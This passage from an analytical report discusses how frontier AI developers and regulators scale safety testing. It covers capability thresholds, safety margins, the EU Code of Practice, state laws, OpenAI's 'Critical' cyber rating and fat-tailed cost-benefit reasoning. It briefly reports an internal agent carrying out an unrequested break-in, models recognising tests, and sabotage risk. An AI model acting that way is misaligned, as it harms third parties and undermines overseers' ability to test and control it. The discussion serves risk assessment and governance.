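In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had crossed the first weapons threshold but not the second. It kept the previous version's biological safeguards for the model's public form, Claude Fable 5.1. Because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, it also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

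OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself, with two thresholds for each category. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. The company starts with automated tests that it can run on many versions of a model. If a model scores above a set level, it may have crossed a threshold, and the company may follow up with a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts or a laboratory study. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

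Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for several kinds of harm, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its framework as addressing risks "in proportion to their severity". The company runs early-warning evaluations, meant to alert it before a model reaches a critical level, then analyses the model more broadly and explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes this addition but criticises the new governance section as thin, because the framework still depends on the company's own judgment with little outside accountability.

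Other developers' policies vary more. All 12 policies covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* address accountability, but only nine cover how often to run evaluations, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven discuss elicitation. The gap in elicitation is serious because this reading of proportionality relies on low scores to justify stopping testing.

### The margin between the alarm and the danger

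A developer that waits until a model reaches a threshold has waited too long, because the model may already be in use. Deeper testing should start earlier, by a safety margin. Suppose that a dangerous model would score 80 on a screening evaluation, the cheap first test. If scores may rise 15 points before the next test, and weak elicitation may hide another 10, then deeper testing should begin at

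*A* = *T* − *g* − *e* = 80 − 15 − 10 = 55

where *T* is the dangerous score, *g* the expected growth and *e* the elicitation error. The developer must then run expensive tests on every model that scores between 55 and 80, including many that are harmless. A very large margin would require deeper testing of almost every model, which is close to what the precautionary reading demands.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a buffer of six times the "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) between a model that passed the tests and one that would be dangerous. It also set aside 1% of compute for elicitation. A year later, the company reviewed its record and found that testers had finished one round three days late, some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer (Anthropic, 2026).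 Anthropic thought the resulting risk was minimal.

The October 2024 version dropped both numbers because, Anthropic explained, the science of evaluation was too immature to predict the right buffer confidently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 instead required a model to be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, unless the company had applied stronger safeguards and then checked that the model did not need even stronger ones. Version 3.4 sets no numerical margin either. Anthropic's reason was honest, and a precise buffer gives little protection if testers cannot measure it. But outsiders cannot check "sufficiently far away" as they could have checked a sixfold buffer.

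### How the Code of Practice scales testing

The Code of Practice gives thresholds a role in EU law, though only for the developers that sign it. Signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated question sets, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They choose the trigger points, for example a set time, an amount of training compute or the addition of new tools. Worrying results should lead to broader or deeper assessment. Whatever the light tests show, signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they put the model on the market.

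Under Measure 4.1, signatories divide each of four main risks into tiers and justify their choice of tiers. The risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories may also consider estimates of the risk or the model's tendencies.

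The same measure requires a safety margin before a developer judges a risk acceptable. The margin must allow for gains in capability after the test, weak elicitation and other errors, and possible safeguard failures. The first two correspond to *g* and *e* in the formula above. The Code doesn't fix the size of the margin, so a developer could satisfy the wording with a small one if it could defend the choice to the AI Office.

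Full evaluations must use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what realistic attackers could achieve. As a guide, the Code also says that most evaluations need at least 20 business days. That is longer than the days or few weeks that METR says companies usually have between finishing a model and its planned release. But it is half the eight weeks that novices spent in the laboratory in the trial by Hong and colleagues, so a developer that wanted to run such a trial before release would have to start with an earlier version of the model.

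Signatories have lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment, including an exemption from using independent outside evaluators. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the older one on suitable lightweight tests, apart from negligible differences, and must have no known feature that would make it riskier. This is the most direct form of proportionality in the Code, and it makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of a tested model. Comparing scores is less useful when both models get nearly full marks, because a much stronger model could then score about the same as a weaker one. Developers would have to rely on the second condition to notice the difference.

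### Which models and harms the statutes cover

Lawmakers also need a threshold to decide which developers have duties at all. They have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate that number before training begins, but can't yet estimate the model's abilities.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
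| Status in December 2026 | In force for frontier models | In force since 1 January 2026 | Enacted, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Size of company | No minimum | Main duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Main duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harm covered | Large-scale effects on health, safety, rights or society, with no figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same figures as California, after amendment |

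The EU's compute threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk. California's threshold is ten times higher and has no comparable exceptions.

As algorithms improve, any fixed compute threshold becomes a less accurate measure of capability. If developers needed only a third as much compute each year for the same result, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds, after three. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to choose which developers to regulate this year, but a poor guide to how much testing a particular model needs.

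Under the definition in California's SB 53, an incident must meet the numerical thresholds for harm and also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. The law doesn't require any particular test for these dangers. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, follow that framework, and summarise its assessments when it releases a new model. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

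New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have barred the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. That wording resembled negligence law and would have let a court consider whether a developer had tested adequately. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on condition of amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Both states now mainly check whether a company has kept its own promises.

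Those promises don't always cover the same harms as the law. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would be far above California's figure and far below OpenAI's, so a threshold designed around OpenAI's definition could come too late to prevent harms that California's law covers. The companies have dealt with this partly by writing separate documents. Anthropic uses its own definition of catastrophic risk in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* and addresses statutory definitions in compliance frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for the same four risks as the Code, among them harmful manipulation, which the *Preparedness Framework* does not track.

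### OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating

OpenAI applied its highest threshold for the first time in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. It based this on a few days of internal tests and the views of experts. After more testing, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find new security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without step-by-step human guidance.

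The rating affected what the company did. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused some training related to Astra, but attributes the pause to the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a different unreleased model. OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity, and limited access to the strongest cyber tools. It acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate work on finding and repairing flaws. It released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, as described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

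Outside tests broadly support the rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on attack scenarios and on challenges involving real software and hardware:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, Elite | 0% | 0% |
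| Full attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which suggests that people's judgments of difficulty don't reliably predict what a model can do. The rating is also open to dispute because Astra failed every Elite challenge. Whether Astra can defeat "many well-protected systems" depends on how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they are.

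The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published stronger evidence on 1 December, reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on the Zero Energy network. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, compared with the median cost of $168. AISI considers its results to support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

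Three conditions limit what the results show about real attacks. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Switching off safeguards is appropriate in a test of ability, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect public use. The missing defenders and the setup error are bigger problems because they may have made the models look more capable than they are. Even so, it would be hard to argue that models which succeeded in every completed run are far below the threshold.

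The speed of the change is a problem for the whole approach. In April, the AI Security Institute reported the first model to finish an easier simulation of a weakly defended network. That model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in three attempts out of ten and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Eight months later, two models had solved a much harder network every time. GPT-5.6 Sol had repeatedly failed to solve Zero Energy, and those results alone gave no sign of what the next model would do. Evaluators can get some warning by counting completed steps, as in the April test, or by using easier tasks, as Irregular did, but they get almost none from a pass-or-fail test at the threshold.

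AISI's result also came three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, too late to inform OpenAI's decision, though it could still confirm it. In this case, OpenAI had already reached the more cautious answer on its own.

### Thresholds without a stated level of risk

Companies rarely explain in their frameworks why they set a threshold at one level of ability rather than another. "Significantly help" could mean doubling the chance of a biological attack or multiplying it by fifty. Whoever chose the threshold must have had some view about how much extra danger was tolerable, but outsiders can't examine that view if nobody has written it down.

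SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, made this complaint systematically in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, specified the abilities at which they would pause development, or had a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

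These scores measure what companies wrote down, so they could underrate a careful developer with a vague framework or overrate a careless one with a good document. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and Google DeepMind's latest version. SaferAI favours numerical risk limits and gives companies credit for them, although other researchers doubt that anyone can yet estimate the risks well enough to use such limits.

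Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose a compromise in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Companies would state a tolerable level of risk, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on those thresholds. This answers much of the complaint. Suppose a company tolerates an added risk of one in 100,000 a year and estimates that a model with a certain ability would add one in 10,000 without safeguards. It would then need safeguards that cut the risk at least tenfold. The estimate might be badly wrong, but critics could dispute it, and testers could still work with a measurable ability.

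### Companies can move their own thresholds

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research twice between April and July 2026. Under the current version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates to twice its normal rate for reasons that probably include automation. For example, if compute and algorithms normally improve by a combined factor of nine in a year, they would have to improve by a factor of 81 in the same time. The July change clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

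That clarification has reasonable grounds, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But the sequence of events looks worse to outsiders. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its earlier research threshold was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the industry, and no longer promises to reduce its own risks to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals do.

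OpenAI has a similar problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, just as Astra approached the Critical threshold. It does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. The previous rewrite dropped persuasion from the tracked categories, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented that rewrite as a sharper focus on the most important risks.

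Companies need to be able to revise their thresholds to correct early mistakes, and some revisions add protection, as Google DeepMind's tracked levels do. But the same people set the threshold, judge whether a model has crossed it and gain from the release. In California, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must now publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In the EU, signatories must give the AI Office their updated frameworks. Developers can still raise a threshold under either rule, but it is harder to do so quietly.

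### When a low score is not enough

Barnett and Thiergart wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to build superintelligent AI. They accept that tests can reveal dangerous abilities, but argue that no amount of testing with present methods can set an upper limit on what a model can do or reliably predict what the next one will do. A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), lists assumptions behind any reassuring result. Testers must have thought of the important ways the model could cause harm, chosen tasks that are good proxies for those harms, and brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions, and want regulators to halt development when developers can't justify them.

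Defenders of thresholds can reply that a safety margin exists because tests are imperfect. When a test targets a narrow ability and uses strong elicitation, a clear failure is decent evidence that the model lacks that ability. A model that can't complete the early steps of a simple simulated attack, even with good tools and many attempts, is very unlikely to defeat a hardened network next week. The reply is much less convincing for next year's model. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra supports MIRI on that point, because a safety margin depends on an accurate forecast of capability growth.

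MIRI's remedy also changes the capability-threshold reading, because it applies the precautionary principle to the tests themselves. If a developer must stop whenever it cannot justify its assumptions, the outcome depends mainly on whether doubts remain and much less on the measured ability.

### Harms that come from behaviour

Some harms don't require advanced abilities. An agent can delete a customer's records if it has permission to delete files, and many earlier, weaker programs could have done the same. A framework that increases testing as abilities approach a dangerous level would never require more testing for this fault.

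The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case because the agent's ability and behaviour both contributed. The agent needed considerable skill, but a cyber threshold measures what a model could do for an attacker, and no attacker had asked for the break-in. OpenAI wrote in a blog post quoted by Axios that, judging by retrospective tests, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. Those safeguards did not apply to the agent because it was still inside the company.

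Developers have started to cover models' behaviour in their frameworks. Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends partly on how much access and trust people give a model, and its Risk Reports must describe what its models tend to do as well as what they can do. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a long chapter on misalignment, and lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The Code allows signatories to consider models' tendencies when defining their risk tiers, but doesn't require them to.

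A model's ability still limits some of these harms, because a model can't carry out a sabotage plan that is too difficult for it. Developers relied heavily on this argument while their models were weak. That argument is now less reassuring about cyberattacks, so for the strongest models, developers have to show that a system capable of breaking into a network won't do so unasked.

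## One testing decision worked through under each reading

Suppose a developer must decide whether to run a €2 million biological evaluation before releasing a new model. The case and its figures are invented.

| Assumption | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous | 2% |
| Chance of an attack if the developer releases a dangerous model without extra safeguards | 1 in 1,000 |
| Deaths in an attack | 10,000 |
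| Value of preventing one death | €5 million |
| Chance that the test detects a dangerous model | 80% |
| Share of the loss that safeguards avert after detection | 90% |
| Chance of a false alarm about a safe model | 10% |
| Cost of the delay after a false alarm | €10 million |

### The cost-benefit answer

At €5 million each, 10,000 deaths come to €50 billion. A one in 1,000 chance of that loss makes the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model €50 million. The test averts some of this loss if the model is dangerous, the test detects the danger and the safeguards work:

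2% × 80% × 90% × €50 million = €0.72 million

The test costs €2 million, and false alarms add €0.98 million (98% × 10% × €10 million). The developer would be paying €2.98 million to avert €0.72 million, so on a plain comparison it should skip the test. Under the British rule of gross disproportion, it would have to run the test if the disproportion factor were above about 4.1 (€2.98 million ÷ €0.72 million). The developer could therefore refuse under the Sizewell B inquiry's factors of 2 and 3, but not under its factor of 10.

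Now suppose that 1% of attacks get out of control and kill 10 million people. Each such attack would cost €50 trillion, which raises the average loss per attack from €50 billion to about €550 billion. The expected benefit of the test rises to about €7.9 million, and the test passes easily. About €7.2 million of that benefit comes from the attacks that get out of control, which have a total probability of 2% × 1 in 1,000 × 1%, or 2 in 10 million.

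Nobody can measure that probability. The developer might get a rough idea of the 2% from its results with earlier models, but the 1% is a share of attacks that have never happened. If the true share were 0.1%, the benefit would be only €1.4 million and the test would not be proportionate on this reading. The answer changes at about 0.3%, or one attack in 320. Even a history of 100 attacks, none of which had killed millions, would be compatible with a share above or below that threshold.

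The cost-benefit reading therefore requires a figure for every step between the model and the deaths. It ignores how reliable each figure is, so a guess of 1% gets the same weight as a measurement of 1%.

### The precautionary answer

On the precautionary reading, the developer should run the test if the 2% has a scientific basis, such as rising scores on virology tasks across several models. If somebody made the number up, the EU courts would probably call the risk hypothetical. The possibility of 10 million deaths strengthens the case for testing, but 10,000 deaths would already be grave enough to justify it. A regulator would still have to consider what users lose during a delay, though it would not have to show that the benefit exceeds €2.98 million.

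Deciding when the developer may stop testing is harder. A clean result lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 2% to about 0.45%. If each further test's errors were independent of the earlier ones, a second clean result would lower it to 0.1% and a third to 0.02%. Each test would cost about €3 million, including the cost of false alarms. Someone has to judge which of these chances is low enough, because the answer can't be worked out from the table. An alarm on the first test would be easier to deal with. It would raise the chance of danger from 2% to 14%, and a cautious developer would add safeguards even though six out of seven alarms are false.

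Applying this reading requires evidence that the suspicion is serious and a decision about how much residual risk is acceptable. The reading gives little weight to how improbable the worst attack is, and none to whether the same €3 million would save more lives elsewhere.

### The capability-threshold answer

The threshold reading depends on the model's score on a cheap screening evaluation, which the table does not include. In the earlier hypothetical example, deeper testing began at a score of 55. The developer would have to run the €2 million test if the new model scored 60, but not if it scored 40.

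The price of the test, the number of deaths and the disputed 1% don't affect this answer. But whoever chose the threshold should have considered the number of deaths. If they had in mind attacks that kill 10,000 people, and virologists later found that some could kill 10 million, the threshold should probably come down. Nobody could tell this from the scores. The threshold also doesn't depend on how many people might attempt an attack, so a model for a dozen vetted laboratories would need the same test as one for the general public.

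| Rule | Every attack kills 10,000 | 1% of attacks kill 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cost-benefit | Skip the test | Run it |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 3 | Skip | Run |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 10 | Run | Run |
| Precaution, if the suspicion has a scientific basis | Run | Run |
| Capability threshold, score of 60 | Run | Run |
| Capability threshold, score of 40 | Skip | Skip |

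### Heavy-tailed losses

The cost-benefit answer changes because the losses are heavy-tailed, meaning their probability falls slowly as they get larger. In the invented case, the worst attack is 100 times rarer than the ordinary one but kills 1,000 times as many people, so it adds about ten times as much to the expected loss.

Economists usually call such losses fat-tailed. A distribution has a thin tail if the probability of extreme values falls exponentially or faster, and a fat tail if it falls more slowly. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares one distribution of each kind for global warming this century. Both put the chance of a rise of 4.5°C or more at about 10%. For 20°C or more, the chance is 0.0045% with the thin tail and 1.7% with the fat one, almost 400 times as high. Pindyck knows of no data that could show which distribution is right.

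The standard example of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a loss *L* exceeds *x* is

*P*(*L* > *x*) = (1 + *x*)^−α

A smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is greater than 1, the expected loss is 1/(α − 1). If α is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite. When α is 1, a loss ten times as large is about ten times as rare, so losses between 10 and 100 add about as much to the expected loss as those between 100 and 1,000, and so does each later tenfold band. If the bands never end, the total grows without limit. The average of past losses would give little warning of this, because it is always finite and jumps only when a new record loss occurs.

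Deaths can't follow this pattern forever, because there are only about 8 billion people. At €5 million each, everyone's death would count as a loss of €40,000 trillion. Since that maximum is finite, the expected loss in the invented case must be finite too. It could be infinite only if some outcomes were worse than losing any fixed sum of money.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Such outcomes are possible in a model that the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman presents in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He asks how much consumption a society should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the distant future. His "dismal theorem" is that, under certain assumptions, the amount has no upper limit.

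The model assumes that people value extra consumption more when they are poor. If consumption today is 1 and future consumption is *C*, then in the model's simplest form an extra unit is worth *C*^−η, where η measures aversion to risk. With η at 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much after consumption falls by 90%, and 10,000 times as much after it falls by 99%. As consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra unit rises without limit.

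Another assumption is that nobody knows how widely future growth might vary. People have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, without firmly ruling out very large values in advance. Suppose growth follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, which has thin tails. A forecaster who is unsure of the spread has to average over many bell curves, and the very wide ones supply most of the extreme outcomes. The result is Student's *t* distribution, which has fat tails. The tails get thinner with more observations but stay fat for any finite number, because past data contain so few extreme events.

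The theorem follows from combining the two assumptions. Let *z* be the size of the fall in consumption, measured on a logarithmic scale. Leaving out constants, the value of an extra unit rises as e^(η*z*), while the probability of such a fall shrinks only as *z*^−(*n*+*k*), where *n* is the number of observations and *k* reflects what people believed beforehand. The expected value adds up the products

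e^(η*z*) × *z*^−(*n*+*k*)

over all possible falls. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the sum is infinite however large *n* is.

But "eventually" can mean at a very large *z*. With η at 2 and *n* + *k* at 20, the product is only about 5 trillionths when *z* is 10, and it reaches 3 billion when *z* is 50. By then consumption has fallen by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, and the whole world would be sharing much less than a cent. The infinity in this example comes from outcomes that make no economic sense.

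Weitzman did not take the infinity literally, and wrote that the result does not mean we should spend all our consumption on climate change. His practical claim is that when losses have no known limit, a cost-benefit analysis may depend mostly on assumptions about extremes that nobody has observed. The invented case has the same problem without any infinity, because whether the test is worthwhile depends on one percentage that nobody has measured.

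### Nordhaus's reply

The Yale economist William Nordhaus, who did much of the early work on the economics of climate change, replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He called the choice of distribution an important point but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. He developed the argument in a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

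One objection is that Weitzman's assumption about value leads to absurd choices. Suppose $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that might hit the Earth and reduce consumption to zero. On his assumption, society should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10²⁰, or far smaller. Nordhaus thinks societies accept tiny chances of ruin when removing them would be prohibitively expensive, so the value of preventing ruin must be very large but finite.

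Nordhaus also doubts that the tails are fat enough. In the draft, Nordhaus uses falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to estimate how quickly economic disasters become rarer as they get worse, and calculates that the theorem would hold only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. But the estimated tail is fatter for falls of more than 70%, and the theorem could then hold with η within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck reports. The disasters also happened in individual countries while the rest of the world could still trade and send aid, so they are a poor guide to a global disaster.

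A procedure that Nordhaus illustrates with earthquakes is more useful for a decision about testing. Planners might keep buildings 100 metres from a fault because of the worst earthquake expected in a century. They can repeat the analysis for the worst earthquake expected in 1,000 years, then in 10,000. If the safe distance levels off, they can stop. If it keeps growing, no best policy exists, and Nordhaus calls this strong tail dominance.

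A developer could do the same with the invented test. The developer should skip it if every attack kills 10,000 people, but run it if 1% of attacks kill 10 million. If one attack in 100,000 would also kill everyone, the benefit of the test rises from €7.9 million to €13.7 million. That raises the most the developer should pay for the test, but the decision is still to run it.

### The value of preventing mass death

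The figure of €5 million per death comes from what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. Someone who would pay €50 to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of dying values a "statistical life" at €5 million.

The method still applies when multiplying this figure by 10 million deaths gives €50 trillion, more than twice what the EU produces in a year, because the risk to each person is very small. If all the victims lived in the EU, the worst branch of the invented case would give each of the EU's 450 million inhabitants about a one in 225 million chance of dying. At the same rate, each would pay about two cents to remove that risk, or €10 million in total. The test removes 72% of the risk, which accounts for the €7.2 million.

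The method can call for more spending than people's incomes allow when the risk to each person is large. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, applies a value of about $10 million per life to AI catastrophe. Avoiding a 1% risk of death would then be worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. Jones therefore also builds a model that accounts for what else people could do with the money. In most of the scenarios considered, spending at least 1% of national output a year to reduce the risk is justified, even if future generations are given no value. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest significantly but points out that Jones does not say who would spend the money.

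Adding up what individuals would pay may leave out some of what makes mass death bad. The two-cent calculation, for example, doesn't include the collapse of hospitals and food supplies, unless people considered these when they valued their own risk. A deeper problem, which Millner (2013) raises in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, is that the usual methods handle changes in population badly. If an economist measures only average welfare, a disaster that killed half of humanity and left the survivors as well off as before would count as no loss. Measuring total welfare avoids this, but it implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with very good lives. Millner prefers to count how far each person's welfare exceeds a fixed "critical level". This gives less weight to the loss of lives only slightly above that level,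 so catastrophes have less influence on the total. Choosing between these measures is an ethical decision, and a developer that multiplies deaths by €5 million has already made one like it, perhaps without realising it.

### Capping the loss

Pindyck proposes capping the value of an extra unit of consumption. That unit may be worth a great deal to people close to starvation, perhaps some multiple of the value of a statistical life, but not an infinite amount. With a cap, the expected value is finite however fat the tail is. A thin-tailed distribution can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, because it can assign more probability to moderate damage.

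In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) accepts that a cap removes the infinity but argues that the answer then depends on the details of the cap. In Pindyck's own formula, for example, if an extra unit of consumption stops becoming more valuable at 10°C of warming, its expected value with the fat tail is about 13 times its value today. If it stops at 20°C, the figure is about 21.

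The invented test is just as sensitive to a cap on the loss from a single attack:

| Largest loss counted for one attack | Expected loss that the test averts | Is it worth €2.98 million? |
|---|---|---|
| €1 trillion | €0.86 million | No |
| €10 trillion | €2.15 million | No |
| €20 trillion | €3.59 million | Yes |
| No cap | €7.91 million | Yes |

The test is not justified if losses are capped below about €15.7 trillion, which corresponds to 3.1 million deaths. A developer that wanted to avoid the test could choose a cap of €10 trillion and describe it as prudent modelling. Under that cap, deaths beyond the first 2 million would count for nothing. That is hard to defend to the other 8 million people the attack would kill, so anyone who proposes a cap on deaths should have to state the number beyond which further deaths would not count.

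A cap on the value of consumption is easier to defend, because a society's ability to pay really is limited. It still leaves a wide range of answers. Weitzman's article also uses a cap, which depends on how much consumption people would give up to reduce the chance of losing civilisation. Call this value λ, measured in multiples of current consumption. If η is 2, the largest share of consumption that people would give up to remove a probability *q* of catastrophe works out at

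*q*λ / (1 + *q*λ)

In Weitzman's example, λ is 1,000 and *q* is 0.5%, so people would give up 83% of their consumption. They would give up 33% if λ were 100, roughly the value of an individual life in such studies, and 98% if it were 10,000. Weitzman doubted that anyone could estimate λ to better than a factor of ten.

Caps do have one firm advantage. Millner notes that when the possible loss is limited, some probabilities are too small to change a decision. In the invented case, if no attack could kill more than 10 million people, the worst branch would stop affecting the decision once its total probability fell below about 6 in 100 million. That threshold is still far too small to measure, but a developer would at least know what it needed to estimate.

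### Does the theorem justify unlimited testing?

If the expected loss from a dangerous model were infinite, a test that averted 72% of it would be worth any price, and so would a second test or a hundredth. But the remaining 28% would also be infinite, so the developer would face an infinite expected loss whether or not it tested. Any other measure with even a slight chance of preventing the disaster would also have infinite value, so the calculation would give no reason to spend the next euro on testing rather than vaccines.

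Nordhaus makes the related point that the theorem gives the value of one extra unit of consumption delivered to the future with certainty, but contains no policies. Even if the first such unit had infinite value, society would not have to save everything. Once society had a guaranteed store of food, consumption could no longer fall to zero, and the next unit would have a finite value.

Millner replies that no climate policy can deliver anything to the future with certainty. In Millner's extension of the theorem, spending changes the probabilities of different outcomes. If moderate spending thins the tail of extreme outcomes enough, the best amount to spend is less than everything. If no amount thins it enough, there may be no limit to how much should be spent. A case for unlimited testing would therefore have to show that more tests keep making the worst outcomes less likely, and that no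 limited amount of testing is enough.

The test and safeguards may not make the worst attacks any less likely. The invented calculation used the same detection rate for both kinds of danger. But an attack that kills 10 million people may require a new pathogen that spreads easily, while the test may measure help with a known one. Anthropic has separate thresholds for these two abilities for much the same reason. If the test still caught 80% of the models that could lead to the smaller attack but only 10% of those that could lead to the larger one, its benefit would fall from €7.9 million to €1.6 million, which is less than its cost. To be worth its cost, it would have to catch about a quarter of the models that could lead to the larger attack. The safeguards must also work against that attack, and people capable of carrying it out may be better at getting round them.

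Nordhaus's version of this objection is that if no policy can prevent the very worst asteroid impacts, those impacts are irrelevant to choosing a policy. Similarly, if a biological test can't detect the most dangerous ability, the possibility of 10 million deaths might be a good reason to develop a better test or restrict the model, but it would be no reason to run the existing test.

In the invented case, plain cost-benefit analysis favours one test but not two, despite the heavy tail. After one clean result, a second test with independent errors would cost €3 million and avert an expected loss of about €1.8 million, including the worst branch. It would be worth even less if it tended to miss the same models as the first.

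Tests also compete with other protections for the same money. Pindyck imagines 12 possible catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10% of a society's output if it were the only one. Society can't spend 120% of its output, so it must spend less than 10% on each. Pindyck's examples of catastrophes other than climate change include a biological terrorist attack and an uncontrollable "mega-virus". The same reasoning applies to a developer's smaller budget.

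Suppose that ten models on the market each carry the same risk as the invented one, and that spending €2.98 million on checking orders for synthetic DNA would prevent a tenth of the attacks those models might lead to. The checks would avert an expected €11 million in harm, compared with €7.9 million for testing one model. If every attack killed only 10,000 people, the figures would be €1 million and €0.72 million. The heavy tail raises both benefits elevenfold, so it strengthens the case for spending on safety in general but not the case for choosing testing over checking orders. It would favour one measure over the other only if that measure worked particularly well against the worst attacks, as a stock of vaccines or a plan to contain outbreaks might.

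Weitzman advised paying much more attention to learning how fat the tail is, and then asking how much any measure would thin it and at what price. For biological risk, that would mean studying how far an engineered pathogen could spread and how quickly health authorities could contain it. In the invented case, this research might show whether the disputed 1% should be 0.1%, which would decide whether the test was worth running. Every developer with a similar model could use the answer, whereas a €2 million evaluation covers only one model.

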